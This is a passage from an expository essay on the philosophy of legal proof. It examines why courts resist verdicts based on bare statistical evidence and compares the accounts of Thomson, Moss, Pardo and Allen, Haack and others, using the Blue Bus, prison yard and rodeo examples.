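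In the Supreme Court's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the same consideration favoured the side with the statistics. Workers at a meat plant claimed pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which the company hadn't recorded. Pardo (2025), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, reports that the Court rejected any general distinction between statistical and individual evidence, and allowed the workers to prove their own hours by an average. The company lost after failing to keep records, whereas a ruling for the rodeo organisers would reward the party that had failed to keep them.

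Another answer keeps the probability at 0.8 but adds a separate requirement about the weight of the evidence, meaning roughly how much relevant evidence there is. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished this weight from the probability of a claim in 1921. You may put the probability of heads at 0.5 both for a coin you have never seen and for one you have tossed 10,000 times, but the second figure rests on far more evidence.

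Dale Nance argues that a defendant shouldn't be liable when evidence one would reasonably expect to see is missing. The probability must still meet the threshold, but the evidence must also be complete enough. A judge could enforce this requirement before the jury deliberates by refusing to let a case go forward on a bus company's market share when nobody has asked for its drivers' logs.

A related proposal requires a probability that new information wouldn't easily upset. The prison yard case fails this test because one eyewitness who saw the prisoner standing aside would greatly lower the probability of his guilt. But no case is entirely safe from further evidence that could change a court's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that the conviction would seem just as wrong if we were assured that no further evidence could ever turn up. Nance's requirement has a similar problem.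 The prison yard case meets it if it demands only the evidence one could reasonably expect, but if it demands more, many victims of secret crimes could never win.

Other writers object that no single figure exists, because a defendant belongs to many groups, each with its own statistics. A company may own 80 per cent of the buses in town, 30 per cent of those on the road after midnight and every scheduled bus on Main Street. This is a good reason to demand the narrowest relevant figure, but critics reply that all evidence has the same problem. Witnesses who give detailed descriptions may be right more often than average and nervous witnesses less often, and a nervous witness can give a detailed description.

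### Evidence with a causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspected that people find something other than completeness missing from statistical evidence. In her example, a swerving taxi forces a woman off the road at night. The woman can't see its colour, but Red Cab operates six of every ten taxis in town that night and Green Cab the rest.

In Thomson's criminal example, Tice and Simonson each want a third man, Summers, dead. They follow him separately and fire at the same moment, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with 5. One pellet hits and kills Summers, and the probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95. Thomson expected readers to feel at least as uneasy about convicting Tice of murder, rather than attempted murder, as about making Red Cab pay.

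She suggested that what lawyers call individualized evidence is evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the disputed fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red taxi four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such causal connection to the disputed fact.

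Under Thomson's distinction, numbers can count as individualized evidence. For example, a rejected job applicant might offer figures showing that the racial makeup of the employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. These figures count as individualized because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

Thomson also suggested that the court in *Smith* was looking for a causal link, since the evidence contained no statistics for the court to reject. This is doubtful, because the plaintiff lost even though the timetable put a driver on Main Street around one o'clock, which helps to explain why his bus would be there.

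Thomson's requirement can't rest on accuracy alone, since she concedes that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic. The usual defence is that a court relying on a causal link doesn't reach the right verdict merely by luck. An example with one witness shows the attraction and the cost. Suppose 80 per cent of the taxis are green, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 70 per cent of the time says that the taxi was red. The odds that it was red are

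1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12

which is a probability of about 0.37. The probability that it was green is 0.63, so a bare threshold would make Green Cab pay although the only witness said that the taxi was red. Adding Thomson's condition prevents this strange result, because no causal evidence points to Green Cab. But Red Cab is below the threshold, so the injured woman gets nothing from either company, and one of them certainly injured her.

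Thomson's condition does help with DNA evidence. Police sometimes find a suspect only by searching a database for a profile that matches a trace, and the evidence against him is then almost entirely the match and an estimate of how rare the profile is. Philosophers disagree about whether this is bare statistical evidence. Under Thomson's condition it isn't, because if the suspect left the trace, that would explain why it matches him.

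The causal link doesn't make the threshold unnecessary. If 1 person in 100 million has the DNA profile, about three people in a country of 330 million would match by chance, and with no other evidence the probability that the suspect is the source is only about 1 in 4. By contrast, a Missouri appeals court held that a match with odds of one in a quintillion was enough for a conviction, in a case where casual contact couldn't explain the location and quantity of the DNA.

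Some writers have tried to state the condition without mentioning causes, by asking whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. The head count at the rodeo would have been virtually the same whatever A did, so on this view it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence against him. A court that decided by likelihood ratios instead of the final probability would dismiss the case.

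The legal scholar Christian Dahlman disputes the figure of 1, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose that before the count you thought it equally likely that 990 or 10 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence. The probability that 990 did is then 0.99 if A climbed it and 0.01 if A paid, so a count of 990 has a likelihood ratio of 99 against A. The count is therefore strong evidence about whether A paid, even though A's choice had almost no effect on it.

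In *Just Probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) uses Thomson's causal analysis to defend the view that standards of proof are just probability thresholds. He argues that a court needs more than statistics to derive the right probability. For example, a company with 80 per cent of the buses doesn't necessarily cause 80 per cent of the accidents. If its rivals' buses have five times as many accidents each, the odds that it caused a given accident are 80 × 1 to 20 × 5, or 4 to 5.

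That is a good correction to Tribe's example, which philosophers now call Blue Bus, and it does not change the threshold. It seems to help less in the prison yard case, where the statistic already counts the people who caused the death. If the causal information confirms the probability of 0.99, someone who wants to acquit needs another reason.

### Knowing that a claim is probable

Thinking about lotteries led some philosophers to the view that verdicts require knowledge. If one ticket in a million wins, a holder can be almost certain that hers has lost, but most people would say that she doesn't know it until she sees the result. She would know it after reading the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than once in a million. Like the ticket holder before she sees the result, a juror in the prison yard case can be almost certain that the defendant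 is guilty without knowing it.

Requiring jurors to know that the defendant is liable would be far too strict for civil trials, since nobody knows that a claim is true if its probability is only 0.6. The philosopher Sarah Moss solves this by requiring knowledge of a probability instead. On her account, a preponderance requires the fact-finder to know that the defendant is probably liable. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires knowing that he is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply that he is guilty. A civil verdict can therefore meet the standard and still be mistaken, because what is probable may be false.

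Moss's civil rule resembles Chief Justice Murray's reading of "satisfied", except that Murray required conviction about the probability and Moss requires knowledge, which takes more than being sure.

The rodeo case is awkward for Moss's account because the court seems to know the probability, which the count fixes at 0.501. She needs to say that the court doesn't know this about A in particular, since it hasn't ruled out facts about him that would make him an exception. That is believable for a real spectator, whose friends and bank records the organisers could check, but less so when, by stipulation, there is nothing more to find out.

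Pardo objects that Moss puts too much of the risk of error on whoever has the burden of persuasion. Jurors might reasonably find the plaintiff's account better than the defendant's without knowing how probable it is. Under Moss's rule the plaintiff would then lose, although the law would let him win. Defendants would suffer too, because they sometimes have to prove a defence by a preponderance, even in criminal trials. Pardo makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Georgi Gardiner, who would require the party with the burden to rule out the most significant ways its claim could be false. He thinks this raises the ordinary standard towards clear and convincing evidence.

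### Better explanations and warrant

Pardo and Ronald Allen do without a probability threshold. In their account, the fact-finder compares the parties' competing explanations of the evidence. A plaintiff wins under the preponderance standard if her explanation is better. A prosecutor needs more, because a defendant can raise a reasonable doubt with a plausible explanation even if it is worse than the prosecution's.

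Pardo therefore sees no paradox in Blue Bus. He argues that people see one because they assume that the company's share of the buses measures the strength of the evidence, and that the standard of proof is a probability above 0.5. Both assumptions are false if the strength of evidence depends on how well it supports one explanation over another. He calls the examples "merely unspecified cases", with too little information to decide either way. He also reports that Allen and Christopher Smiciklas found that there is no general distinction in American case law between statistical and other evidence, so philosophers who try to explain the distinction are explaining intuitions about stories rather than a feature of the law.

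This theory is the most realistic description of how lawyers argue, and it fits the psychologists' finding that jurors build stories. It also gives a sensible result in the prison yard, where the defendant's explanation, that he was the one who stood aside, fits all the evidence. But the theory needs an account of what makes one explanation better than another. If "better" means more probable, the comparison is close to Cheng's ratio rule and has the same problem in the *Popi M*, where the better of two explanations was still probably false. Pardo says that fact-finders may consider explanations that neither party has offered but don't have to. Under that rule, one judge could find for the shipowners and another against them without either making a mistake.

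If "better" means something else, such as more coherent or more complete, the court may choose the less probable account. Pardo could reply that no one can calculate the real probability anyway, and he calls objective probabilities of disputed facts "a type of epistemic fantasy". That is often true of ordinary trials, but the probability can be calculated in the rodeo example, which makes the example useful even though it is unrealistic.

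Haack also abandons probability, but she doesn't make the verdict depend on what the parties argue. In *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law*, Haack (2013) again measures proof by warrant, which in her wider theory depends on how strongly the evidence supports the claim, how secure the evidence is, and how much of the relevant evidence it includes. The head count is secure, but it includes almost nothing about A. So neither the claim that he paid nor the claim that he didn't has much warrant, and she sees no reason why the two degrees of warrant should add up to 1.

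She also recounts Voltaire's complaint in 1766 that judges in Toulouse counted a piece of hearsay as a quarter of a proof and a rumour as an eighth, then added the fractions, so that eight rumours could make a complete proof. Probability theory doesn't permit this either. As with Bentham's witnesses, eight people repeating one rumour provide no more evidence than one of them.

Haack's account explains well why thin evidence is unsatisfying, but it has no rule for combining the three qualities. If one claim has stronger support and another has more complete evidence, it may be impossible to say which has more warrant, yet a standard of proof has to separate claims that pass from claims that fail. Haack also says that modern trials presuppose that a better warranted claim is more likely to be true. If so, we can ask how likely a claim is to be true when it has just enough warrant for a verdict,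 and the answer would be a probability. Probabilists who understand probability as support from the evidence are closer to Haack than her rejection of their numbers suggests.

### Whether the reluctance is a mistake

A few probabilists keep the threshold and reject the intuition against relying on bare statistics. They point out that people readily convict on eyewitness testimony, even though it is often wrong and leading questions and other outside influences can distort it. If people accept a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time and refuse a statistic that is right 80 per cent of the time, their verdicts will be less accurate. Experiments have confirmed that people resist bare statistics, including outside the law, but this resistance can be a bias even if it is widespread.

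An earlier article by Ross proposes reconsidering the usual intuition about Blue Bus in particular, which writers have long treated as decisive. Real cases give this some support. In England, *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) concerned a woman who had died of a cancer caused by asbestos. Her employer had exposed her to a small amount of it, which raised her risk by about 18 per cent. About 18 of every 118 such cancers would then be due to the employer, a probability of roughly 0.15. The claim succeeded only under a special rule for that disease. *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof* uses the case to discuss whether bare statistics can ever satisfy the balance of probabilities.

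Suppose instead that a factory's chemical had tripled the risk of a disease. The chemical would have caused the illness of two in three exposed patients, but doctors might be unable to tell which ones. If courts refused all such statistical evidence, the factory would pay none of them. This result would be harder to defend than a verdict for the bus company, because the patients and their lawyers could not have found better evidence.

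The bias theory is much less convincing about the prison yard, because one reason for acquitting there doesn't depend on how people feel about numbers. Dahlman argues that verdicts based on statistics alone add no incentive to obey the law, because they treat people the same whether or not they obeyed it. A prisoner who sees the attack begin, and knows that the court will convict everyone in the yard, gains nothing legally by standing aside. Similarly, a rodeo spectator who expects to be billed whether or not he pays at the gate has no legal incentive to pay there.

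A probabilist can accept this argument and keep the threshold by counting the lost deterrence as a further harm of convicting on such evidence. With Blackstone's ratio of 10, convicting all 100 prisoners does 10 units of harm and acquitting them does 99, so the lost deterrence would have to be worth more than 89 units to change the result. It might be worth that much if courts regularly convicted on such evidence, but hardly in a single case that no other prisoner would hear about. Many people would still want to acquit in that case, and an argument from deterrence can't explain why.
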